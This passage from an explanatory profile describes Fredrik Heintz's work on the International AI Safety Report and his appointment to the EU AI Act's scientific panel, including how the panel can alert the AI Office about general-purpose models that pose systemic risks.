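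The third is the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Work on the text ended nine days after the Commission delivered its proposals, so Heintz's work on the two must have overlapped. The main problem the safety report addresses is how little anyone knows about the risks of general-purpose AI. For uncertain risks, it sets out the strength of the evidence and where experts disagree, and it makes no policy recommendations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations either.

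Heintz's work on the safety report is consistent with his work on the Commission, since he has said that he wants Sweden to invest more in AI and that he wants governments to know what could go wrong. The safety report recommends no policies because that was a condition of the project, so the omission doesn't show that he has no policy views or prefers to keep them private. The Commission's proposals are better evidence of what he wants governments to do, though he shared responsibility for them with its other members.

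### The EU's scientific panel

In July 2026 the Reasoning and Learning Lab announced that the European Commission had appointed Heintz to its scientific panel on AI, as one of 60 independent experts. The panel, set up under the AI Act, helps enforce the Act's rules, especially those for general-purpose AI. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on how to evaluate them and which ones pose systemic risks. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Office a formal alert, and the Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model.

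This gives Heintz a part in decisions that a Senior Adviser to the safety report does not have, since the report's writers can decline an adviser's suggestions. The Commission can also decline to act on an alert, but it has legal powers to investigate and can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations on its behalf. When Heintz told Aktuellt in September that too few outsiders were evaluating AI systems, he had already joined the panel, whose members could be asked to do such evaluations.
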